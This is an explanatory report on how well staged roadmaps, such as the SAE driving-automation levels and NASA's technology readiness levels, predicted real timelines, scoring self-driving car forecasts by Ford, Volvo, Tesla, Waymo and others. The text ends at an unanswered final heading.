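# How well have staged technology roadmaps predicted real capability timelines?

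## What is a staged roadmap, and how can it be scored as a forecast?

A staged roadmap divides a technology's progress into levels or milestones and gives or implies a date for reaching each one. The levels and the dates often come from different people. In driving automation, the levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to safety when something fails, without relying on a human to take over. The dates came from carmakers. Anders Eugensson, Volvo's director of governmental affairs, told a conference that the company was "fairly confident" it could start selling Level 4 cars to individual drivers in 2021, according to Insurance Post's *Volvo to launch autonomous cars in 2021*. Only Eugensson's statement is a forecast, because SAE's definition doesn't predict when Level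 4 cars will arrive.

A level scale is a numbered series of categories, like SAE's. It contains no dates and becomes part of a staged roadmap only when somebody adds them.

### Two level scales

SAE International issued its standard, J3016, in January 2014 to give engineers, lawyers and journalists a common vocabulary. The table below follows the April 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. "Fallback" is SAE's word for what must happen when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

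| SAE level | Name | What the system does | Who handles fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warnings and momentary interventions | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed control, not both | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed control together, while the driver watches the road | Driver | Limited |
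| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The entire driving task | A person who must respond when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | The entire driving task | The system | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The entire driving task | The system | Unlimited |

For the person behind the wheel, the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

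The last column refers to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless truck collects parts inside a sea port and takes them in daylight, by one prescribed route, to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Driving that route at night would be outside the truck's domain.

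Level and domain are independent, and SAE International concedes that it combined them into a single set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of any system from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, so a prediction that "Level 4 vehicles" will exist by 2021, with no domain specified, was already true when it was made.

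NASA uses its technology readiness levels (TRLs) for a different purpose, to state how far a single technology has progressed from an idea to working equipment. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from the British innovation network KTN, dates the scale to 1974 and attributes it to NASA's need to buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions. The National Academies date its introduction to the 1980s, with seven levels, which a 1995 white paper extended to nine. The table paraphrases the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*.

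| TRL | Evidence in hand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the critical function (proof of concept) |
| 4 | Components or a rough assembly work in the laboratory |
| 5 | Components or a rough assembly work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype or model of the system works in a relevant environment |
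| 7 | A prototype of the system works in its operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real missions |

Other agencies have since adopted the scale, and some have tailored the definitions to their own products, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels*. TRL 6 may therefore mean different things in different organisations.

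TRLs mark successive stages in one technology's development, whereas SAE levels sort products, and one car can have several levels at once. For example, SAE describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking.

### What the numbers allow

Whether arithmetic on numbered levels means anything depends on the type of scale. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. On an ordinal scale, they give rank but not distance. For example, you can't work out from the places in a race whether the runner-up finished a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the step from 20 to 30. Calendar years also form an interval scale.

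SAE puts its own levels in the weakest class, calling them "nominal, rather than ordinal", and denies that a higher number implies greater merit, more sophisticated technology or later deployment. It was less consistent at first. In *Automated Driving*, a leaflet summarising the 2014 edition, SAE advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels" on the front but wrote on the back that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

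"Nominal" is probably too weak a description, because from Level 0 to Level 5 the machine does more of the driving or does it in more places. But the levels don't rank difficulty, which a forecaster needs to know. A shuttle on a fenced track is Level 4 and comparatively easy to build, while a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder.

TRLs are ordinal, so they rank stages of development without measuring the time between them. TRL 5 is the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 9, but a project at TRL 5 may not be halfway through its schedule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each step up to TRL 5 takes six months and each step after it takes three years. A project then reaches TRL 5 after two years out of fourteen, or one-seventh of the way through. If the durations were swapped, it would be six-sevenths of the way through. The TRL definitions give no reason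 to prefer either fraction, or the one-half that the number 5 suggests.

Average levels aren't meaningful for the same reason. Renumbering an ordinal scale loses no information if the order stays the same, but it can change which project has the higher average. If project A has one component at TRL 3 and another at TRL 7, and project B has both components at TRL 5, each averages 5. Squaring every level preserves the order but puts A ahead, 29 to 25. Taking square roots also preserves the order, but B then leads by 2.24 to 2.19.

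People still average ranks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf) as 1, 2 or 3 on up to twelve dimensions of risk and averages the ratings, with a cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium risk. Its other rules use only the order of the ratings: any 3 makes the agent high-risk, and a highest rating of 2 makes it medium-risk. The average never changes the classification, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one rating is above 1, and that rating already makes the agent medium- or high-risk.

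### Four claims in one chart

Whoever draws up a staged roadmap pins a level scale, which is ordinal at best, to the calendar. That can involve four claims:

1. Order: the stages arrive in the sequence of their numbers.
2. Completeness: the technology passes through every stage and skips none.
3. Spacing: the gaps between stages have certain lengths, or at least certain proportions.
4. Dates: each stage arrives by a stated time.

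A full set of dates also commits the author to an order and a spacing, but an order and a spacing don't commit the author to any dates. These claims can fail separately. For example, a company might plan in 2016 to reach three stages in 2018, 2020 and 2022, then reach them in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Every date was three years too early, but the order, completeness and spacing were correct, and anyone who noticed the first delay could have corrected the remaining dates exactly by adding three years to each.

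Some forecasters who used the SAE levels expected them to arrive out of order or expected one to be skipped, so reading the level numbers as a timetable would misstate their forecasts. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reports that Ford's chief technical officer, Raj Nair, gave the problem of handing control back and forth between car and driver as the reason to go straight to Level 4 without a Level 3 product. In Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (June 2016), Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a transport research programme at Berkeley, expected Level 4 within a decade, thought Level 3 might never happen outside traffic jams, and put Level 5 at 2075.

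The planned time between a roadmap's stages can prove wrong before its final date arrives. Scientific American reported that Volvo planned a public field test of 100 prototype cars in Gothenburg in 2017. Auto Express' *Volvo's ‘Drive Me’ self-driving car programme delayed* reported that, at the end of that year, the first families in the trial had cars they had to supervise with their hands on the wheel, and Volvo had postponed the Level 4 test cars until 2021. Volvo still said customers could have "a fully autonomous car" in 2021, so the time between trial and sale had shrunk from about four years to almost none.

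### Scoring a date

Ford made one of the more precise forecasts of the period, naming a level of automation, a use, a kind of domain and a year. In a press release of 16 August 2016, which Electrek reprinted, Ford said it planned to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 vehicle in commercial use for ride-hailing or ride-sharing in 2021. Ford's website added that the vehicle would work within geo-fenced areas (areas with a boundary set on a digital map) and would have no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that sales to consumers would come later.

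In July 2021, Ford, the ride-hailing company Lyft and Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford partly owned, announced an autonomous rideshare service in Miami. On 17 December, RTTNews' *Lyft, Ford And Argo AI To Launch Autonomous Rideshare Service In Miami* (2021) still gave the start as "later this year". On 10 January, Intelligent Transport's *Lyft and partners launch autonomous ride-share service in Miami* (2022) reported that passenger rides were running, with safety drivers in the cars.

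If "arrival" means that members of the public can hail a Level 4 Ford, the forecast is a hit, provided the first ride took place before New Year. The safety driver's presence does not change this, because under J3016 a level expresses the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that it is incorrect to call a Level 4 design Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it on the road. A journalist had already taken the generous view in Input's 2021 article *You could soon be hailing self-driving Ford cars in Miami or Austin*, crediting Ford with "making good on its promise".

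If "arrival" instead means a car carrying passengers with nobody ready to take the wheel, the forecast is a miss. It is also a miss on volume, since the plan was for fewer than 100 cars at first across Miami and Austin. The miss is the fairer verdict, because Ford itself had written "No driver required" above its promise. But the hit follows from the standard's own rule, so a level number alone is a poor test of a forecast, and a scorer has to name something that an outsider can observe.

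"Arrival" has at least three common meanings, which can be years apart: a demonstration, a product or service that the public can buy, and mass use. Volvo once had targets for two of them, with a first Level 4 model due in 2021 and Level 4 capability in a third of its new range by 2025, according to SAE International's *Q&A*, an interview in the association's magazine. Checking a sales forecast against a demonstration, or a mass-use forecast against the first sale, will make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

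Some stages are too vague to be proved wrong. The Miami service would begin with human backup drivers and "go fully autonomous at an unspecified date", according to AP's *Ford, Argo AI to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Lyft Network*. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, since some people reserve it for Level 5 while some American state laws apply it from Level 3 upwards. Volvo's promise of "a fully autonomous car" is testable only because other statements tied it to Level 4.

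Some forecasts can be scored before their date arrives. A forecast that a technology will arrive by 2040 succeeds if it arrives early, but cannot fail until 2040 is over. A forecast that it will not arrive before 2040 fails if it arrives early, but cannot succeed until 2040 begins. People confuse the two. Shladover complained in Scientific American that he used to say Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, and others quoted him as saying it would arrive in 2040. His 2075 forecast cannot yet count as a success, but the decade he gave for Level 4 ended in June 2026, so that forecast can be scored.

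A yes-or-no score also discards information about how early or late a target was met. In the Miami example, a difference of a few days around New Year could turn a hit into a miss. Schedule slippage, the actual duration minus the planned duration, divided by the planned duration, keeps more of this information. But the same delay produces a higher percentage on a shorter target. The imaginary company that ran three years late throughout has a slippage of 150 percent on its two-year target and 50 percent on its six-year target. Comparisons between forecasts should therefore also give the delay in years. Both measures should use the first published target date, because postponing a target creates a second forecast without replacing the first.

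Projects that never finish are easy to overlook. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Argo's two main backers shut it down in October 2022 and that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Anyone who later asks the surviving robotaxi companies how long development took will miss Argo. Suppose ten projects each plan to take five years, and four finish after six years while the other six close. The average slippage among the finishers is only 20 percent, but most of the forecasts never came true at all. Avoiding this distortion requires listing forecasts as people make them and following every one, including those for projects that later close.

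Volvo's belongs on such a list. In January 2022, just after the deadline, Volvo Cars (2022) was still only planning an unsupervised driving feature for a forthcoming electric SUV. It gave no release date, only the condition that the feature first be proved safe on highways. In July 2026 the company confirmed that it had stopped developing functions based on lidar, a laser sensor, for its EX90 and ES90 models. It was paying Norwegian owners about $1,900 a car for a sensor that never did anything, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026). The sensor's supplier had gone bankrupt, so the failure was partly commercial. A missed date counts against the whole project, and other evidence is needed to show how much the technology was to blame.

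## How accurate were the dates predicted for self-driving cars?

By September 2022, nobody had correctly predicted when self-driving cars would arrive in large numbers, according to *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, in which Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues systematically reviewed forecasts for passenger cars in the United States and worldwide. Driverless taxis have since spread to more than a dozen American cities, and a few of the forecasts have come true. But many companies that promised their own products were years late or gave up. More than half of the company forecasts in the review were for cars sold to private buyers, and Tesla did not put a car with no steering wheel on sale until November 2026.

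### What people predicted

The review team searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between January 1990 and September 2022, and a fourth for reports by government agencies and research organisations. They found 2,421 results and read 633 in full. A hundred of these contained a date, but most repeated someone else's forecast, so the team followed the citations back to the originals and ended up with 67 timelines from 43 sources.

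Six of the 67 forecasts concern automated highways, an older scheme in which equipment built into the road would help control the cars. Of the other 61, eight are dates by which the technology would work (technical capability), 27 are dates by which people could buy or use it (commercial availability), and 26 are estimates of its market share by a given year.

The next table gives the median number of years between a forecast and the date it named, with the number of forecasts in brackets. When a forecaster gave a range of years, the team recorded the first year as the optimistic prediction and the last as the conservative one.

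| SAE level | Technology ready (optimistic) | Commercially available (optimistic) | Commercially available (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 (1) | 5 (3) | 8 (2) |
| 4 | 6.5 (2) | 5 (7) | 7 (2) |
| 4 or 5 | 4 (2) | 4 (9) | 8.5 (2) |
| 5 | 6 (3) | 13 (8) | 31 (1) |

These samples are too small for fine distinctions, and the reviewers had to infer the level from context when a source didn't name one. The median forecast dates put Level 3 and Level 4 cars on sale before the technology works, which is possible only because different people made the two sets of forecasts. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the more cautious forecasters predicted when the technology would work but declined to predict a launch date, so the launch forecasts came from the optimists.

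Forecasters put Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere, 13 years away and all lower levels four or five years away. That gap is probably real, but they did not put Level 4 any further away than Level 3.

Because company statements were too numerous to search systematically, the team looked through newspapers and press releases from 2010 to September 2022 for predictions by the major companies operating in the United States. They found 36 and warned that the sample might be biased. The median prediction was 4.5 years for private cars (20 predictions), 3.5 years for taxi and delivery services (10) and 1.5 years for working technology (6). Across all 36, the median was four years, compared with six in the research literature.

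The review offers two explanations for that difference. Companies have a financial interest in sounding close to success, and outsiders lack current information about technical progress, so they extrapolate from older technologies such as digital cameras and smartphones. The companies had not got a single launch date right by 2022, even though the second explanation suggests that their better information should have made their dates more accurate.

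The predictions did slightly better than that "none" suggests. The reviewers marked 23 of the 36 company predictions as unfulfilled, but two of those, one from BMW and one from Ford, were for 2022 and still had three months to run. Another 12 weren't yet due. The last, a Renault-Nissan prediction of self-driving taxis in 2020, has no mark, although its date had passed. The headline finding is also limited to mass deployment. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020.

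### Ten company dates, scored in December 2026

Eight of the company predictions that the reviewers left unmarked were due between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. The table below includes four of them and six older predictions. It omits the dates given by Motional, Pony.ai, Honda and Nissan, so it doesn't show the industry's hit rate.

"Arrival" means that a member of the public can ride in, or take delivery of, a car that drives on public roads with nobody inside ready to take over. A general forecast is a hit if any company achieved this by the end of the stated year, while a promise about a company's own product is a hit only if that company did. "Late" covers products that arrived after the stated date or are still on the way. "Abandoned" means the company went out of business or stopped the project.

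| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | Self-driving cars commercially available before 2017 | Late by about four years (taxis, Phoenix, 2020) |
| Intel | 2012 | Driverless vehicles commercially available in 2022 | Hit, as a taxi ride |
| Tesla | 2016 | Driverless vehicles commercially available in 2018 | Late by about eight years (taxis, 2026) |
| Continental | 2016 | Automated vehicles available on controlled-access highways in 2025 | Hit, as a taxi ride |
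| Cruise | 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in cities by 2019 | Abandoned, after a small launch in 2022 |
| Ford and Argo AI | 2017 | Level 4 vehicles in production for ride-hailing in 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Renault-Nissan and Microsoft | 2017 | Driverless taxis available in 2025 | Hit, by another company |
| Volvo | 2017 | Self-driving cars available for highways in 2021 | Abandoned |
| Aurora | 2019 | Self-driving taxis on the road in 2024 | Hit, by another company |
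| Tesla | 2019 | Driverless taxi service run by Tesla owners in 2020 | Late, and still not running |

Of the ten predictions, four were correct, three were late and three were abandoned. The correct ones all looked at least five years ahead, and the others all looked less than five years ahead. The two groups predicted different kinds of events, so this doesn't show that longer-range forecasts are more accurate. A general forecast comes true if anyone succeeds, whereas Ford's came true only if Ford did. Waymo's success alone is enough to make all four correct predictions true, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate successes.

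Two of the hits also depend on what the forecaster meant. The review lists Intel's and Continental's predictions under private cars. If Intel meant a car that people could buy, its prediction was wrong. If Continental meant the same, the accuracy of its prediction depends on whether a Level 3 car counts, and the makers that sold those have since withdrawn them. If Continental meant a taxi service, its date was nearly exact, because Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

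Among the systems that arrived late, the size of the error varied considerably. Google allowed about four years and needed eight, a schedule slippage of 100 percent, while Tesla allowed two and needed ten, a slippage of 400 percent. Tesla missed other dates besides its 2016 forecast. The review lists 2017 for a coast-to-coast driverless trip, and 2019 and then 2021 for Level 5. Most of these dates were only a year or two away when Tesla gave them, so it soon missed each one and then set another about as close.

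General Motors' Cruise shows why "late" and "abandoned" can be hard to separate. Cruise started a driverless service in 2022, three years after its target. Someone scoring the forecast at the start of 2023 would have called it late but basically sound. Later that year, one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, and California's regulators intervened. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

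### What is on the road now

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), it was running in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, up from six metropolitan areas in February. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. It reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and, Nusca writes, was giving more than half a million a week by 19 November.

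Those are the company's own numbers, but the California Public Utilities Commission separately publishes data from operators' filings. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than in September 2025, but only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April. If the national figure is right, California accounts for around 70 percent of the total.

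Rides are a better measure than miles of whether self-driving cars have arrived, because mileage can grow while use falls. In California, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of its miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparation for new territory.

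Waymo has a working product, but its forecasts for less than a year ahead are running late too. It aimed to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and with six weeks left it had reported a little over half of that. In February it planned to enter more than 20 more cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all American. It had planned to start commercial service in London in September, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, reported in the middle of that month that Waymo still had no permit.

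Remote staff still help Waymo's driverless cars. They did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about four times per hundred rides. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time in 2026. The freeway service that made Continental's prediction correct had therefore lasted a year, with a gap of more than two months in the middle.

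Tesla reached the same stage much later, and its service is much smaller. It reported 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo had passed 270 million by the end of June. On 2 November Tesla opened in Fort Worth, its seventh city with no monitor on board, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).

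Chinese companies, Baidu and Pony.ai among them, run driverless taxis as well, so the American figures understate the world total.

### A few years late, or the wrong product?

The better forecasts for taxis in selected cities were wrong by a few years at most. In 2016, Steven Shladover forecast Level 4 automation within a decade. If he meant driverless taxis on ordinary city streets, he was right, and they arrived about six years before his deadline.

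Chris Urmson's 2014 forecast for self-driving cars was wrong, but his 2019 forecast was nearly right. In 2014, while working on Google's cars, he predicted that his son, who would reach driving age in 2019, would never need a licence because self-driving would be everywhere. In 2019, by then running Aurora, he said that perhaps thousands of automated vehicles would be on the road by 2024. Waymo's rides more than tripled to 15 million in 2025, so it gave fewer than five million in 2024. At today's ratio of rides to cars, that would take roughly 700 vehicles. Urmson's number was too high, but he was right about the kind of service and about right on the timing. Both forecasts looked five years ahead, but in 2019 he predicted a limited fleet instead of a car that would replace human driving.

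The forecasts were most clearly wrong about private cars. Of the 30 company predictions in the review that were not about technology alone, 20 were for private cars and 10 for taxis or deliveries. Tesla's customers still have a Level 2 system that they must supervise. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the company now promises unsupervised driving on their cars by the middle of 2027, and that for a decade its usual answer had been the end of the following year.

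The nearest thing to a driverless car for private buyers is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began taking orders on 13 November 2026 at $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). It planned the first deliveries for December in Austin. If they happen on time, Intel's 2012 forecast will have been four years too early for cars sold to private buyers, which is respectable for a forecast made ten years ahead. But most people would expect a driverless car on sale to work in more than one city.

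The operational design domain probably explains why taxis came first. A taxi company can pick its streets, add more when the cars are ready, and keep staff on call, but a private owner expects to be able to drive to another state. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces estimates of Waymo's service areas as of 1 September. These areas total about 1,600 square miles in a country of more than three million, and driverless cars have not arrived outside them.

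Ford and Cruise both chose the product that worked, taxis in limited areas, but still failed. They misjudged who would build it, or how much money and time it would take. Even Waymo depends on owners willing to wait for profits. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Agrawal and colleagues consider the lack of consistent rules, especially federal ones, the most critical barrier to self-driving cars, and counted only 19 states with laws on testing by July 2022. Permits do cause delays, as Waymo found in London. But regulation can't be the main reason that Ford and Tesla missed their dates, because Waymo was operating under the same federal rules, and California's freeway ban was a response to how the cars drove. The pandemic better explains some companies' delays, because it cut demand for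 shared rides, and both Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions while trying to save money.

Some forecasts may have been too pessimistic. In 2022 Zoox, a robotaxi developer, estimated that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. That was already wrong if "deployment" means taxis in selected cities, but it may yet be right if it means cars that can go anywhere. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in all conditions without human help would never exist, and nobody has built one so far.

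The market-share forecasts are proving much less accurate than any of the launch dates. Most of the fleet-wide forecasts in the review put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 percent of all vehicles by 2030 and more than half by 2050. Some went much further, such as Arbib and Seba's 2017 prediction that Level 5 vehicles would account for 95 percent of use by 2031. The United States has more than 250 million vehicles, so even 10 percent would be over 25 million. Waymo had at least 3,800 on 1 September 2026, according to the estimates in Herger. Even if it doubled its fleet every year from then on, it would not pass 25 million until 2039.

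## Did driving automation advance in the order of its levels?

SAE International never claimed that driving automation would advance in the order of the levels in its J3016 standard, which specifies no "order of deployment". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, told SAE International (2021) that it "is a convention. It could be other than it is".

Levels 1 and 2 reached ordinary roads before any higher level, but the higher levels did not arrive in order. Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver in 2020, while the first Level 3 car available to customers was a Honda leased from March 2021. Waymo reached Level 4 without ever having sold a Level 3 product. By early 2026, Mercedes and BMW had decided to drop Level 3 and return to Level 2.

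### Level 3 cars came and went

Four carmakers built a Level 3 system for private customers, and one of them never switched it on.

| System | Offered from | Where the driver could look away | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot (A8) | Never | Divided highways, up to 60 km/h (planned) | None set |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot (Legend) | March 2021 | Congested Japanese expressways, below 50 km/h | ¥11 million for the whole car, lease only |
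| Mercedes Drive Pilot (S-Class, EQS), Germany | May 2022 | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, then 95 km/h from early 2025 | From €5,950 with tax |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | 2023 | Some highways in California and Nevada, up to 40 mph, in clear daylight | Hardware plus $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (7 Series) | March 2024 | German motorways with separated carriageways, up to 60 km/h | €6,000 with tax |

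In 2017, Audi presented the A8 as the first car in the world with Level 3 automation. Three years later, Audi's head of development, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, said that no country could yet approve such a function in a production car, according to Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020). The A8 was due for a facelift the following year, so Audi gave up on Level 3 for that generation. The rules were a real obstacle, because although Germany had changed its traffic law to allow Level 3 in 2017, the technical regulation for approving a car came into force only at the beginning of 2021, according to Automotive World's *Conditionally automated driving*, a reprinted Mercedes press release.

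Level 3 might have reached the market before the driverless taxi if regulators had moved faster. But Audi also had other reasons for leaving Level 3 out of the A8. It described automated driving as extremely complex and expensive to develop, and Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* adds that expected demand in each country influenced the decision.

Honda's car was barely a commercial product. Honda (2021) planned only 100 of them, and Ohio State University's *Honda unveils first self-driving car with level 3 autonomy* reports that the system worked only in traffic slower than 50 km/h. Mercedes and BMW had promised Level 3 or better in models due in 2020 and 2021. Mercedes took its first orders in May 2022, about two years late. BMW began fitting its system in March 2024, about three years late and in a different model from the one it had named.

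Mercedes took Level 3 furthest. By the end of 2024 it had approval to use Drive Pilot at up to 95 km/h on all 13,191 km of German motorway, and it hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). BMW's system was slower but could drive in the dark, which BMW Group advertised as a first in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*.

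Regulation is a weaker explanation for why both companies then stopped, because they already had approval in Germany. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. BMW's €6,000 system let drivers look away from the road in traffic jams. Its replacement, a Level 2 package that costs €1,450 in the iX3, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road.

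Mercedes also had a supply problem, because it had ended its contract with Luminar, which made Drive Pilot's lidar and later went bankrupt. But Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, quotes a company spokesman who conceded that the system didn't have "much benefits" for customers and expected a better one within two or three years. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global.

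Steven Shladover's 2016 forecast that Level 3 might never happen outside traffic jams was nearly right. The exception was the 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot, which Mercedes released in 2025 and withdrew from the S-Class about a year later.

### Why the handover is hard

A Level 3 driver may watch a film but has to come back when the car asks. Suppose the car is on a motorway and is about to reach the limit of what it can do:

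1. The car has to recognise the limit early. It might be the end of a traffic jam, the end of the motorway or a failing sensor.
2. The driver has to look up, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and take the wheel. Mercedes allowed at most ten seconds for this. In ten seconds a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h, 264 metres at 95 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.
3. The car has to keep driving in the meantime. If another vehicle swerves into its lane, it can't leave the problem to somebody who is still putting down a newspaper. Wendling's view is that a Level 3 car must manage every safety- and time-critical situation itself and hand over only afterwards.
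4. If the driver is ill or asleep and never responds, the car has to stop by itself. Drive Pilot braked to a halt in its lane, while Honda's system tried to reach the hard shoulder.

A manufacturer that builds a Level 3 car has already built much of a Level 4 system. Mercedes duplicated the brakes, steering and power supply and considered lidar essential. But a Level 3 car lacks a guarantee that it can always reach a safe state without help. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. The manufacturer pays for most of the Level 4 hardware and accepts liability while the system is driving, but the customer still has to stay awake.

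The manufacturer also has to check that the driver is fit to return. Honda's *Traffic Jam Pilot* describes a camera in the car that monitors which way the driver is facing, whether the eyes are open and whether the driver is moving. The camera can detect a sleeping driver, but a driver whose eyes are open may still not know what is in the next lane. Under J3016, the driver is also supposed to notice some failures, such as a broken suspension part, without any request from the car, so a driver absorbed in an email has to feel that something is wrong.

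Restricting a Level 3 system to easy conditions doesn't solve this. A system for traffic jams has to hand back control whenever traffic clears, and S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons customers were disappointed. A system that worked in more conditions would interrupt the driver less often, but the car would be moving faster at each handover and would have to handle more kinds of emergency alone.

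### Why Waymo skipped Level 3

Google had the same problem in its tests. John Krafcik told reporters in 2017 that the company had once planned a motorway system that would call on the driver when necessary. Google dropped the idea after cameras inside its test cars filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones around 2013. Ford's Raj Nair gave a similar reason in 2016 for going straight to Level 4.

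Removing the driver's role ended the handover problem, but the car then had to handle every difficulty by itself. Waymo made that manageable by limiting where its cars go, because a company can map one district precisely and train on its junctions. A robotaxi company can also afford better sensors. Motional, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, puts more than 30 on each car, and The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026) points out that a taxi operator saves a driver's wages, while a private buyer just pays more.

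Waymo skipped Level 3, even though its test cars had safety drivers. J3016 would still class those cars as Level 4. Judged by what the safety drivers did, the cars would be closer to Level 2, where the human's job is to watch the road. Waymo then moved to cars with nobody at the wheel, without a commercial stage in which the person could look away but had to stay ready.

The remaining humans are in an operations centre, and what they do there can change the car's level, though a passenger might not notice any difference. For example, a double-parked van might block a robotaxi's lane, so that the only way past is over a double yellow line. According to Wendling, the car is Level 4 if a remote employee sends instructions and the car carries them out, but Level 3 if the employee steers it past the van with a joystick.

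### Levels and driving conditions

The grid below places four products by level and operational design domain. An empty cell means only that none of these four belongs there.

| Human role | Motorways only | City streets in a mapped area | Motorways and city streets across a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: watches the road | BMW Motorway Assistant | | Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| Level 3: may look away, must return on request | Mercedes Drive Pilot | | |
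| Level 4: never has to take over | | Motional robotaxi, Las Vegas | |

Most people probably imagine a self-driving car as one that can go anywhere without a driver. Companies have approached that goal from two directions. Robotaxi operators started without a driver and are expanding the areas they serve. Carmakers' systems already work across a large area, but the driver still has to watch the road.

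When Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, its system moved up one row and two columns to the right. Neither system is simply more advanced than the other. The level fell from 3 to 2, but the newer system can follow a whole navigation route, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights, while Drive Pilot could only stay in its lane on a motorway.

Carmakers have invented labels for this, which journalists also use. "Level 2+" refers to systems that allow hands-free motorway driving, and "Level 2++" to those that also handle city streets, though usage varies and no standard defines either. SAE International rejects both labels. "There are no in-betweens!" Wendling said, arguing that either the person in the seat has to watch the road or the car is doing all the driving.

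She is right about the driver's duties, which are the same at Level 2++ as at Level 2. The labels survive because they give buyers a rough idea of the domain, which the official number leaves out. But they are of little use in a forecast because they have no agreed definition, so a company that promises "Level 2++ by 2028" can decide afterwards what it meant.

### Could the levels still arrive in order?

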